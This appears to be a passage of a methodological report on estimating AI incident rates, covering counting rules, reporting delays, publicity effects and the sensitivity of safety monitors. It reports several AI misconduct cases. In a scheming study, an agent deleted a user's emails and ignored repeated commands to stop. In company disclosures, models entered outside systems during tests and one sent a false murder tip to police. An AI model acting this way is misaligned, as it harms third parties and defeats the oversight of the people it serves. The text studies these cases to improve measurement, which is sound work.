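The researchers removed duplicates and composite stories from the OECD's 77 entries, which left three cases. One typical entry, *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (OECD, 2026), summarises research on nearly 400,000 messages from 19 users. It could count as one incident, as up to 19 or as thousands. *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth* (OECD, 2025) combines several lawsuits in one entry. The AI Incident Database can undercount because it groups "variants" with the same causes, harms and system under the first reported incident, so a failure that recurs a thousand times may count as a single incident.

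An explicit rule for what counts as one incident makes totals easier to compare. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) groups each harmful event or continuing episode with any later lawsuits and investigations, and counts them as one incident. The paper applied this rule to three databases, checked the OECD's entries for actual harm and merged duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents, 6,129 of them from the OECD's monitor. The monitor alone had listed 9,218 a few months earlier.

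The rule works for counting events, but a rate needs the same unit in its numerator and denominator. Dividing undesired conversations by relevant conversations gives a meaningful share. An "episode" may last for thousands of messages, so dividing episodes by messages would make long, harmful relationships with a chatbot look rare.

### When to abstain

The evidence was too weak to classify for three of the other questions Mengesha and colleagues tried. One was how many US residents lose money to deepfake investment scams. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but the FBI reported on AI's role only for 2025, when about 4,400 complaints mentioned AI.

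Exposure was even harder to estimate. The number of American internet users hardly changed, so dividing complaints by it would make the problem look about 50 percent worse. Scam attempts probably grew faster than complaints, so dividing by attempts would suggest that people had become better at spotting scams. The researchers thought this more likely than not, but they had no reliable count of attempts, so they abstained.

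Deliberate attacks often cause this problem because attackers don't publish their failures. For AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, recorded breaches fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose by 40 percent. The number of failed attacks is unknown, the firms and agencies that supply the breach data change from year to year, and most of the breaches were at organisations of unknown size.

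Wrongful arrests based on facial recognition raise a different difficulty because state and local police, who run most searches, do not publish a combined total. The known cases come to a few a year, while federal agencies alone had run about 60,000 searches by April 2023. The researchers could estimate only the share of places where police use the technology, by extending a trend from 2020, and that share would stay the same if every force doubled its searches. Abstaining from estimating a rate is useful here because it shows that the number of searches by local police is missing.

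### Comparing reports when use is unknown

An analyst who has no exposure data can still compare the mix of reports about different systems. Drug regulators have the same problem. They receive reports of side effects but do not know how many patients took each drug, as *Detecting adverse high-order drug combinations from individual case safety reports* (2025) points out. One of their standard tools is the proportional reporting ratio, which that paper credits to Evans, Waller and Davis (2001). Applied to AI, the ratio compares a failure's share of reports on one system with its share of reports on all the others.

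| | Reports of this failure | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Other systems | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

**ratio = (40 / 200) / (100 / 2,000) = 0.20 / 0.05 = 4**

The failure's share of reports is four times as large for system A as for the other systems. The number of users cancels out, because if ten times as many people used system A, both the 40 and the 160 would grow tenfold. A general readiness to complain about system A also cancels out. A news story about this failure on system A doesn't, because it would raise the 40 but not the 160.

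However, the ratio is not a failure rate. If people used system A 10 million times and the other systems 5 million times in total, system A would have 4 reports of the failure per million uses and the others would have 20. System A's reported rate would then be one-fifth of the others' rate, even though its ratio is 4.

The ratio also depends on unrelated failures. If the developer fixed the faults behind 120 of the 160 other reports, the ratio would rise from 4 to 10, even though the failure had not become more common. If instead a price rise added 600 complaints, the ratio would fall to 1 and the signal would disappear. An analyst should therefore treat a high ratio as a reason to read the 40 reports and look for exposure data.

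Small counts make the ratio unreliable. *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025) gives the example of a drug with 1 report of a side effect where 0.001 would be expected, and another with 100 where 0.1 would be expected. Both have 1,000 times the expected number, but the first depends on a single report. In this section's earlier example, the ratio is 4, and chance alone allows a range from about 2.9 to 5.6. With a tenth as many reports in every cell, the ratio would still be 4, but the range would be about 1.4 to 12.

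Drug researchers therefore set extra conditions before they call a ratio a signal. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025), on a dangerous breakdown of muscle, used a closely related ratio of odds. It required the lower end of the 95 percent range to be above 1, more than 100 reports for the drug, and a strict statistical test adjusted for the number of drugs compared. System A, with 40 reports, would not qualify. A threshold this high suits a large drug database, but most AI failures would never reach it.

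Published formulas for the proportional reporting ratio also differ. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026) defines it as the drug's share of reports of one side effect divided by its share of all other reports. That version gives 3.7 for system A, so comparing ratios across sources requires checking which formula each one used.

### Are incidents growing more slowly than use?

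*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It takes the increase as a sign that people are deploying AI faster than they can make it safe. Trout and colleagues divide incidents by use and reach a much more optimistic conclusion. From 2023 to 2025, their index of incidents grew by a factor of 3.8 and their index of use grew by a factor of 19, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent.

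The incident index combines incidents reported in the news, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on things like banned accounts and removed content. The usage index combines users, messages, tokens, and business spending on model access, which gets double weight. The analysis comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in whether AI is insurable, but the appendix describes the analysis's weaknesses frankly.

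The result does not depend on any one source. When the analysts left out each series in turn, incidents per unit of use fell to between 11 and 31 percent of their 2023 level. When they also left out pairs, the rate fell in 44 of the 45 versions. Missing data for 2023 partly explain the exception.

Business spending rose 25-fold, and token counts include long reasoning and AI answers in Google searches, so both may exaggerate the growth in opportunities for failure. ChatGPT's weekly users grew only about sixfold between January 2024 and December 2025. If that figure replaced the usage index, Stanford's incident count per user would still have fallen by roughly 60 percent, and Trout and colleagues' incident index by almost 40 percent. Public incidents therefore very probably grew more slowly than use.

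The 80 percent drop in incidents per use doesn't show that the systems became more reliable, because the reporting probability may also have fallen. If the failure rate and the reporting probability had each fallen by 55 percent, the drop would have been the same. Trout and colleagues suspect that news-based incidents became increasingly under-reported as AI grew more familiar. A database that relies mainly on about 120 named contributors is also unlikely to process 19 times as many incidents just because use has grown 19-fold. Leaving out one series at a time cannot reveal a bias that the remaining series share.

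The company figures may err in the opposite direction, since better detection leads to more bans and removals even if behaviour stays the same. They also include harm that the companies prevented. The search for relevant lawsuits included disputes over training data. A developer can face such a suit before anyone has used its product, so dividing these cases by use makes little sense.

The comparison of OpenAI's moderation with ChatGPT messages uses only one company's data and shows a fall of only 12 percent in a year, while the combined index fell by an average of about 55 percent a year. Better detection at OpenAI may explain some of this difference, but the difference is still a reason to doubt that failures per use fell by anything close to 80 percent.

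Fewer incidents per use would not necessarily mean less harm per use. Trout and colleagues point out that the worst incidents have become more serious, from a chatbot that invented an airline's refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. If the average incident became five times as harmful while incidents per use fell by 80 percent, harm per use would stay the same.

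## Telling more failures from more reporting

Dividing the number of reports by usage does not correct for changes in the probability that a failure gets reported. Four things often change this probability, and each shows up differently in the data.

| What changes | How it shows | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Delay between failure and report | The latest months look low, then fill up as late reports arrive | Divide by the share that normally arrives by then, or compare months at the same age |
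| Publicity | Reports jump after a news story, mostly for the failures it described, including old ones | Compare with other failures, or with dates on which no story ran |
| Search effort | A company finds many failures within days, but they happened over several months | Run the same search on older records and divide by the number searched |
| Definitions or law | The count steps up or down when a rule changes, mostly among borderline cases | Apply one rule to both periods |

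### Correcting for delay

Recent months usually look too good because some of their failures have yet to reach the data. The standard correction uses the share of cases that normally arrive within a given time:

**estimated cases = reports so far / share normally reported by now**

If people report 40 percent of cases within a month, 20 early reports imply about 20 / 0.40 = 50 cases. The table applies this at the end of September to a hypothetical failure that never becomes more or less common:

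| Month | Reports so far | Share normally reported by now | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| July | 45 | 90% | 50 |
| August | 35 | 70% | 50 |
| September | 20 | 40% | 50 |

The raw reports fall by 60 percent from June to September, although nothing has improved. Epidemiologists call this kind of correction nowcasting.

The estimate for the newest month is also the least certain. Even if the 40 percent is exactly right, 20 early reports are consistent with anything from about 35 to 70 cases. If no reports have arrived yet, the formula gives zero, but five real cases would produce no early reports about 8 percent of the time.

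The correction fails if the reporting delay changes. Suppose a news story prompts people to report 80 percent of September's cases within the month. The analyst then has 40 early reports, divides by the old 40 percent and estimates 100 cases when there were only 50. The analyst can detect the mistake by waiting, because few further reports for September will arrive.

The share also has to come from months old enough that their reports are complete. In recent months the slowest reports are still missing, so reporting looks faster than it is and the correction comes out too small. Even a perfect correction only estimates how many cases people will eventually report, so it leaves out failures that nobody ever reports.

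Abraham and colleagues use this method on deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database. Since 2021, the median delay has been one day and the mean 17 days, and 97.7 percent of incidents have arrived within four months. They therefore correct only the last four months, and never multiply a count by more than five. If only a tenth of a month's incidents had arrived, the right multiplier would be ten, so the cap would halve the estimate. Delays before 2019 often lasted years, because people found old cases in retrospect. The average delay for self-driving cars is 170 days, so an analyst who used the deepfake delays for car crashes would correct recent counts far too little.

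Annual incident totals also depend on when they are counted. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the AI Incident Database keeps updating its counts for past years. A fair comparison would set the 2025 total as it stood in April 2026 against the 2024 total as it stood in April 2025, because today's figure for 2024 includes an extra year of late reports.

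### What drug safety shows about publicity

*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared voluntary reports of drug side effects with a fuller count. In the median study, 94 percent of side effects went unreported. If people reported 12 percent of side effects instead of 6, the number of reports would double even though the number of side effects stayed the same.

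A scare in New Zealand shows how large such a surge can be. In 2007 the manufacturer of Eltroxin, a thyroid hormone tablet, changed its inactive ingredients but kept the same active one. According to *Thyroxine: anatomy of a health scare* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009), the national monitoring centre had received 14 reports of side effects in 30 years, then received more than 1,400 in 18 months. A later study by Faasse and other colleagues found that after television coverage, reports of the symptoms mentioned on air rose more than reports of other symptoms. Comparing changes across symptoms can therefore reveal the effect of publicity even when the total number of reports can't.

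Some patients may really have felt worse because they expected to, so publicity can add cases as well as reports. The same could happen with AI if other criminals learned from a story about a deepfake scam how profitable it was.

Not every warning causes a surge in reports, though. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman et al., 2014) compared reports for 100 drugs before and after the US drug regulator issued a safety alert, then repeated the comparison with sham alerts, dates on which nothing had happened. Reports rose after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham ones. A few drugs did show a surge, but without the sham dates, readers could easily have attributed all 21 rises to publicity.

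A second supposed pattern, the "Weber effect", is that reports about a new drug climb for two years after its approval and then decline. In a companion study of 62 drugs, Hoffman and colleagues found that most did not follow it. A regulator that adjusted every drug's reports for the expected peak would have created false trends in most of them. An AI analyst should likewise measure the effect of publicity on the data at hand before correcting for it.

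Suppose a newspaper runs a story in May about a chatbot that invents court cases, and complaints about invented cases rise from 100 in April to 180 in May. Complaints about the chatbot's other errors rise 20 percent, from 200 to 240, probably because more people used it. If 60 of the 180 complaints concern failures from before May, and all of April's concern failures in April, then complaints about same-month failures rose from 100 to 120. That is also 20 percent, so there is no sign that invented cases became more common per use. The check is imperfect because the story may also have made people more likely to report failures that happened in May.

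### A break in the deepfake record

A more ambitious approach is to estimate the effects of publicity and use together and see what they leave unexplained. Abraham and colleagues tried this with 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025.

1. They estimated exposure from the GitHub stars of deepfake software, and public attention from Google searches for "deepfake".
2. They fitted a statistical model that predicts each month's incidents from exposure, attention and a smooth trend over time.
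3. They compared the actual number of incidents with the prediction, and called the difference (on a logarithmic scale) excess risk.
4. They ran an algorithm that looks for lasting shifts in the level of this excess.

The algorithm found a break in March 2022, after which the average excess stayed higher for the remaining 43 months. Raw counts were near zero until 2023, so the researchers conclude that the underlying risk rose about a year before the counts did.

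That would be a valuable early warning, but the date depends on the settings:

| Version of the analysis | Main break |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, in which a star loses half its weight every 24 months | March 2022 |
| Sensitivity check, also with 24 months | September 2021 |
| Sensitivity check with 6 or 12 months | February 2022 |
| Version that divides the period more finely | January 2023 |

The paper does not explain why two versions that use the same 24 months differ by half a year. In the finest version, the main rise comes when the raw counts rise, so it gives no early warning. The excess also returns almost to its long-run average in 2025, although that period has the most incidents per month.

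The early data are sparse. Judging by the monthly averages, the database had about 14 deepfake incidents in the five years before March 2022 and perhaps ten more in the rest of that year. The break could easily move by months depending on whether a few contributors happened to notice a few articles. The paper also credits a TikTok policy change in August 2020 with a significant drop in risk, based on the three months before it and the three months after. At the average rate for that time, those six months would contain one or two incidents.

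The researchers attribute the March 2022 break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. Both appeared on GitHub in 2023, too late to have caused it.

GitHub stars are a weak proxy for exposure. They come from people who browse code, while many people who make deepfakes use a commercial app and never visit GitHub. News about deepfakes can also attract stars, so the count partly reflects publicity. The researchers rescaled the index to run from 10 to 100, so exposure in the model can grow at most tenfold, however much the number of stars grew.

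Google searches are a more reasonable proxy for attention, since they track public interest over time. But incidents also cause searches, as when fake images of Taylor Swift spread in January 2024 and people searched for "deepfake". Adjusting for attention may therefore subtract part of a real increase in incidents. Public searches also may not match the interest of the journalists and volunteers who supply the database.

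The estimated effect of attention is too uncertain for a precise correction. A rise of one standard deviation in searches, about 24 points on a scale of 100, was associated with 88 percent more incidents, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of about 15 percent to a fourfold rise. The researchers acknowledge that no adjustment can fully separate the spread of deepfakes from greater vigilance. Their analysis is good evidence that recorded incidents rose sharply and stayed high, but weak evidence that risk rose first.

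### Public posts about misbehaving agents

Social media can capture failures that are too technical or minor for the news. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected posts on X about AI systems that appeared to scheme, that is, to covertly pursue goals their users or developers did not want. It also counted related behaviour, such as openly ignoring a direct instruction. In one case, an agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages and carried on after repeated commands to stop.

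The sample covers 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Every post had to mention AI, include a keyword for scheming or alarm, and contain an image or a link to a chat.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap language model judged possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at least 5 out of 9 for evidence | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removing duplicates and experiments | 698 |

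Removing duplicates matters a lot here because the deleted emails case alone accounted for 112 posts. The researchers also checked the larger groups by hand. Their software had merged six unrelated cases in which Claude deleted data, so they separated them.

They then compared the first month with the last:

| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | ×4.9 |
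| Posts that passed the first screen | 31,159 | 53,449 | ×1.7 |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | ×1.3 |

Incidents per screened post almost tripled over the five months, which is better evidence of more failures than a rise in the raw count. The researchers used the same method throughout, so their own search effort does not explain the rise. If people had simply posted more about AI, incidents would have grown only about as fast as the other posts.

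The comparison can't rule out a change in which experiences people post or how well they document them. The scoring instructions give zero to a post without a transcript, however serious the claim. So if users learn to attach a screenshot of the agent's log, the number of incidents rises even if the number of complaints does not. Of the 698 incidents, 516 received a 5, the lowest qualifying score, so slightly clearer evidence could have been enough for many posts to qualify. A viral story might also encourage other users to post about their own agents, and removing duplicates would correctly leave those posts in.

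The comparison also does not adjust for how much people used agents. Several popular coding agents came out during those five months, including OpenClaw, an open-source system that can act on a user's accounts. If the share of users who attached good evidence had doubled, the threefold rise per screened post would shrink to about 1.4-fold, and a 40 percent increase in the use of agents would explain the rest. The doubling and the 40 percent increase are invented, but nothing in the data rules them out.

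Shaffer Shane and colleagues list most of these alternatives themselves. They compare their data to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients can report reactions to medicines, because individual reports in both may be unreliable but still useful in aggregate. The growth is a good reason to investigate, and some of it is probably real. To find out how much, the researchers would need monthly figures for agent use and a survey of the failures users did not post.

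### The company disclosures of 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several cases in which their models had acted on real outside systems, mostly during tests. The table lists five of them in the order they began.

| Event | Happened | Company found it | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | By 24 July | 30 July |
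| OpenAI agents make thousands of edits to a German coding wiki | From mid-May | Weeks before it became public | September |
| An OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Mid-August | By 24 September |
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | July | By 21 July | 21 July |
| Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Within about two months | 9 October |

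At least three of these five cases began before July, but none became public until 21 July, and all five were public less than 12 weeks later. Anyone who dated them by publication would therefore place all five in that period. The Hugging Face breach became public first, although it was one of the last to happen.

That breach prompted the search for others. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing its own test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It went through 141,006 runs and identified all three incidents by the next day. Anthropic reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the three events might never have been recorded as incidents.

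OpenAI also found more cases by reviewing past activity. CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies* relays a Reuters report that further incidents emerged during the company's review of the Hugging Face breach. The Medicare case came to light while OpenAI was reviewing earlier activity, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The company told the Australian agency on 10 September, 84 days after the event. The government had made the case public by 24 September, when Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reported it.

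The Philadelphia case took almost as long to become public. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model sent its invented tip about an unsolved murder on 18 July. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police announced it on 9 October and criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them. The police had treated the tip as spam, so their own records contained no sign that an AI had written it.

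A cluster of disclosures therefore dates the search, not a rise in failures. Sorting the cases by when they happened is better, but it still isn't enough. A review can find only failures in the records that it covers, and companies usually have more records of recent tests than of old ones. In this hypothetical review, the number of incidents rises fivefold while the failure rate halves:

| | Runs reviewed | Incidents found | Incidents per 100,000 runs |
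|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 10,000 | 1 | 10 |
| April to June | 100,000 | 5 | 5 |

To find out when the failure rate rose, a company would have to run the same search on every month's records and publish both columns. The rate may well have risen in 2026, since newer models are better at breaking into systems and companies give them more freedom in tests. But the disclosures would look much the same if the rate had been flat all year.

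More searching does not always find many more failures. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later search by Anthropic that covered about 3,400 times as many records as the July review but raised the total only from three incidents to four. The July review had concentrated on the runs most likely to contain this kind of failure. The number of incidents per record would be thousands of times lower for the second search, so such rates are comparable only between searches of similar records. The small increase also suggests that few incidents of this kind remained to be found, provided that the automated scan could recognise them.

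Companies can also become less willing to disclose as cases accumulate. OpenAI had known about the German wiki for weeks before Reuters reported on it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that the event was "similar to the ones we'd shared". That is an understandable way to choose examples to publish, but it makes the disclosures unreliable for counting failures. If a company discloses only new kinds of failure, its disclosures will decline even while the same failure keeps happening.

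Incident counts from late 2026 onward will be hard to compare with earlier ones. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment as they happen, blocks them and alerts a person. This should increase recorded attempts and reduce successful ones. Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). While access is off, any drop in incidents involving the live internet will mostly be because models lack the opportunity. An analyst should mark both changes on any chart of incidents and avoid drawing a trend line across them.

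### When the definition or the law changes

The definition of a reportable failure may change next. OpenAI is developing a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour in training, testing and use, according to Fortune (2026). If the framework covers minor cases that the company did not previously disclose, the number of failures it reports will jump when the framework takes effect.

A narrower reporting rule has the opposite effect. Suppose companies report 100 robotaxi crashes a month, 60 of which cause more than $1,000 of damage. If a regulator then requires reports only for crashes above that amount, the count falls to 60 and the cars appear 40 percent safer. Analysts can correct for this by applying the new threshold to the old reports as well, which gives 60 a month in both periods. This works only if the old reports include the amount of damage, so a database should keep the original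 details as well as the final category.

If the old records lack the details needed to apply the new rule, staff can classify new cases under both rules for a few months. If the new rule captures 150 cases for every 100 under the old one, multiplying the old counts by 1.5 makes the two periods roughly comparable. The analyst should calculate this factor separately for each failure mode, because a wider definition may triple the count of permission errors but leave the count of deleted files unchanged.

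Neither method works when a law requires reports of cases that nobody recorded before. If hospitals must start reporting AI errors they never logged, there are no old cases to reclassify, and a few months of double classification will not show how many errors went unrecorded in earlier years. The analyst then has to start a new series on the day the law takes effect.

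## Measuring what a monitor misses

Nobody can read 481 million transcripts, so a search on the scale of Anthropic's depends on a monitor, an automated or human check that flags suspected failures. To estimate the number of failures from the number of flags, a developer has to know the monitor's sensitivity, the share of real failures it flags.

### Why reviewing the flags is not enough

Suppose a monitor flags 2,000 of a million conversations, and reviewers read all 2,000 and decide that 1,600 are real failures. They now know that 80 percent of the flags are right, but not how many failures the monitor missed in the other 998,000 conversations. The flagged conversations would look the same whether it missed ten failures or ten thousand.

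Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy, which shows whether a man has cancer, only if his PSA is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml. Most men below the threshold don't have a biopsy, so doctors don't know how many of them have cancer.

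*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that when doctors verify only a test's positive results, its sensitivity looks too high and its specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears) looks too low. In the monitor example, the reviewed cases alone give a sensitivity of 100 percent, because the monitor flagged all 1,600 known failures. They also give a specificity of zero, because it flagged all 400 conversations known to be harmless. A developer might believe the sensitivity figure even though the specificity figure is obviously wrong.

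Medical researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, in which 26 percent had the bias without their authors recognising it. Another review found it in 54 percent of 112 studies in major journals.

### Auditing a random sample

To estimate how many failures the monitor missed, reviewers have to read some of the conversations it did not flag. In a random audit, they select these conversations by chance. Suppose they draw 5,000 of the 998,000 unflagged conversations and find 3 failures.

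1. The failure rate among unflagged conversations is about 3 / 5,000, or 0.06 percent.
2. Applied to all 998,000, this gives about 600 missed failures.
3. Adding the 1,600 that the monitor caught gives 2,200 failures in total.
4. The monitor's sensitivity is therefore about 1,600 / 2,200, or 73 percent.

A standard medical correction, by Begg and Greenes, works the same way. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes how the method uses the share of verified patients who have the disease to estimate how many unverified patients have it.

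Three failures are very few to base an estimate on. If reviewers repeated the audit, they might easily find one or six. The table shows how much chance matters for this audit and two others.

| Unflagged conversations audited | Failures found | Estimated misses | 95% range for misses | 95% range for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 740 | 68% to 100% |
| 5,000 | 3 | 600 | 120 to 1,750 | 48% to 93% |
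| 50,000 | 30 | 600 | 400 to 850 | 65% to 80% |

The reviewers found 3 failures, so the monitor may be catching nearly everything or missing half. Even if they had found no failures, the monitor could still have missed several hundred. The PSA paper concludes from simulations that the usual corrections are inadequate when there are few misses (false negatives, in medical terms).

The sample also has to be random. Suppose the reviewers instead read 5,000 unflagged conversations that users had complained about, and found 150 failures. The same arithmetic would give 30,000 misses, which is too high, and a sensitivity of 5 percent, which is too low, because conversations that lead to complaints are much more likely to contain failures.

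Reviewers also miss failures, and they probably miss more when no flag shows them where to look. If they recognised every flagged failure but only half of the unflagged ones, the monitor would actually have missed about 1,200 failures, and its sensitivity would be 57 percent. Mixing flagged and unflagged conversations and hiding the monitor's verdict from reviewers makes the comparison fairer. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), people checked a language model's verdicts. The paper acknowledges that the form showed them each verdict, which probably drew their answers towards it.

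### Sampling suspicious cases more heavily

Reading 50,000 conversations to find 30 failures takes a lot of reviewers' time. If the monitor gives each conversation a suspicion score, reviewers can concentrate on those just below the flagging threshold. They have to weight each failure they find by the inverse of its chance of selection. If they read 1 in 20 conversations from a group, each failure they find in that group counts as 20.

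In this example they still read 5,000 conversations, but a fifth of them come from the 20,000 most suspicious:

| Unflagged conversations | Number | Audited | Failures found | Weight | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most suspicious | 20,000 | 1,000 | 18 | 20 | 360 |
| All others | 978,000 | 4,000 | 1 | 244.5 | 245 |
| **Total** | **998,000** | **5,000** | **19** | | **605** |

The estimate is almost the same as before, but the reviewers have 19 failures to study instead of 3. Without the weights, they would have calculated 19 / 5,000 × 998,000, or about 3,800 misses, which is six times too many.

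The estimate is still rough, because the single failure in the second group accounts for 40 percent of it and for about 90 percent of its sampling variance. If the reviewers had not drawn that conversation, they would have estimated 360. The method therefore saves more reviews when the score places more of the missed failures in the suspicious group. If 570 of 600 missed failures were in that group, these 5,000 reviews would be as precise as about 32,000 random ones. If the score were unrelated to failure, the estimate would be slightly less precise than one from a purely random sample.

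The image-sharing platform Pinterest measures harmful content this way every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how it estimates the share of all views that go to content breaking a given policy. An item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. A small constant added to the score keeps every item's chance above zero, because weighting can't correct for items that could never be selected. A language model labels the sample, and the estimate weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection.

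Samples drawn using the risk score contained 6 to 11 times as many violating items as samples of the same size drawn by views alone. The gain in precision was smaller. In a simulation, the share of violating items in the sample rose from 0.5 to 1.9 percent, and the 95 percent range became 46 percent narrower. Favouring high scores too strongly reduced precision. Raising the score to the fourth power made the range 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few items received enormous weights.

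Another simulation used a less accurate score to represent an outdated safety model. The range widened by up to 63 percent, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3 percent of the true value. Developers can therefore use an unreliable monitor to choose which conversations to read, as long as they record each conversation's chance of selection.

Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between their measurements and confirmed user reports. They say this is partly because some users don't report harmful content they were looking for. Pinterest keeps the actual levels of harmful content confidential, so outsiders can check the method but not the results.

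The same sample can also help estimate harm in experiments. Pinterest runs hundreds of experiments at once, and *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) explains that labelling a separate sample for each would cost too much. The company instead uses the daily sample to learn how risk scores relate to actual harm, then applies that relationship to the scores in each experiment. This saves a lot of labelling, but the estimates would be misleading if an experiment changed the content so that the same score meant a different risk.

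### Correcting flags that nobody has reviewed

In the example, people read all 2,000 flagged conversations. When a language model is the classifier, it may flag far too many to read. The Rogan–Gladen correction, a 1978 method from epidemiology, estimates the true failure rate from the share of conversations flagged and the classifier's false positive and false negative rates.

Some flags are real failures that the monitor caught, and the rest are harmless conversations that it flagged by mistake:

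flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless conversations that the monitor flags, or 1 minus the specificity. Solving for the true rate gives

**true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)**

In the example, the monitor flagged 0.20 percent of all conversations, and its false-alarm rate was 400 out of about 997,800, or 0.04 percent. The formula gives (0.20 − 0.04) / (72.7 − 0.04), which is 0.22 percent, or 2,200 failures per million. This result must match the audit because it uses the audit's figures. The formula becomes useful the next month, when the developer has a new count of flagged conversations but no time to review them.

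The result then depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated failures per million |
|---|---|
| 0.02% | 2,480 |
| 0.04% | 2,200 |
| 0.09% | 1,510 |
| 0.20% | 0 |
| 0.25% | −690 |

Raising the false-alarm rate from 0.04 to 0.09 percent cuts the estimate by about a third, while lowering the sensitivity by five percentage points raises the estimate by only 7 percent. Almost all conversations are harmless, so even a small increase in how often the monitor flags them by mistake produces hundreds of extra flags.

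Such small false-alarm rates are also hard to measure. Among 5,000 harmless conversations, the monitor would flag about 2 at a rate of 0.04 percent and 4 or 5 at 0.09 percent, so chance could easily make one rate look like the other. If the developer saw 2 false alarms in 5,000, the 95 percent range for the false-alarm rate alone would allow anywhere from about 770 to 2,700 failures per million. Reviewing the flags avoids this problem, because once people have confirmed 1,600 failures, the developer only has to divide that number by the monitor's sensitivity.

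Pinterest normally reports its figures without the correction. Dobi and colleagues recommend applying it when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate (in the example it is a fifth). They also treat any sudden rise as suspect, since for rare harms the labelling model's mistakes usually raise the measured rate. Before accepting a rise as real, they relabel the same items and send those that most affect the estimate to specialists.

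### When the classifier is a language model

Researchers now often use a language model as a "judge" to grade another model's answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to such grades. In its example, the judge accepts 90 percent of correct answers but also 30 percent of incorrect ones. This judge would give a model that is right half the time a score of 60 percent and a model that is right 90 percent of the time a score of 84 percent, so an improvement of 40 percentage points would look like one of 24.

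To correct the score, people have to grade some answers so that researchers can estimate the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues calculate that for a judge like this one, about 200 human-graded answers can narrow the 95 percent range to ten percentage points. That is narrow enough to compare models that are often wrong, but too wide to measure a failure that occurs in 0.2 percent of conversations.

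The correction also matters most for rare events in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares human and AI reviews of scientific papers. A GPT-5.4 judge decided whether two reviewers had made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1 percent and a specificity of 96.8 percent. At those error rates, the formula lowers a raw share of 5 percent to 2.1 percent but barely changes a raw share of 20 percent. Two human reviewers agreed so rarely that false matches made up much of their apparent agreement. The paper's main conclusions were the same with or without the correction.

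Correcting a measured rate for the judge's errors can fail when there are few human labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* tested whether language models recommend products that are missing from a shop's catalogue. For a film catalogue, the researchers estimated the judge's specificity from only three human-labelled examples of missing titles, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. They kept the raw rates as their main result.

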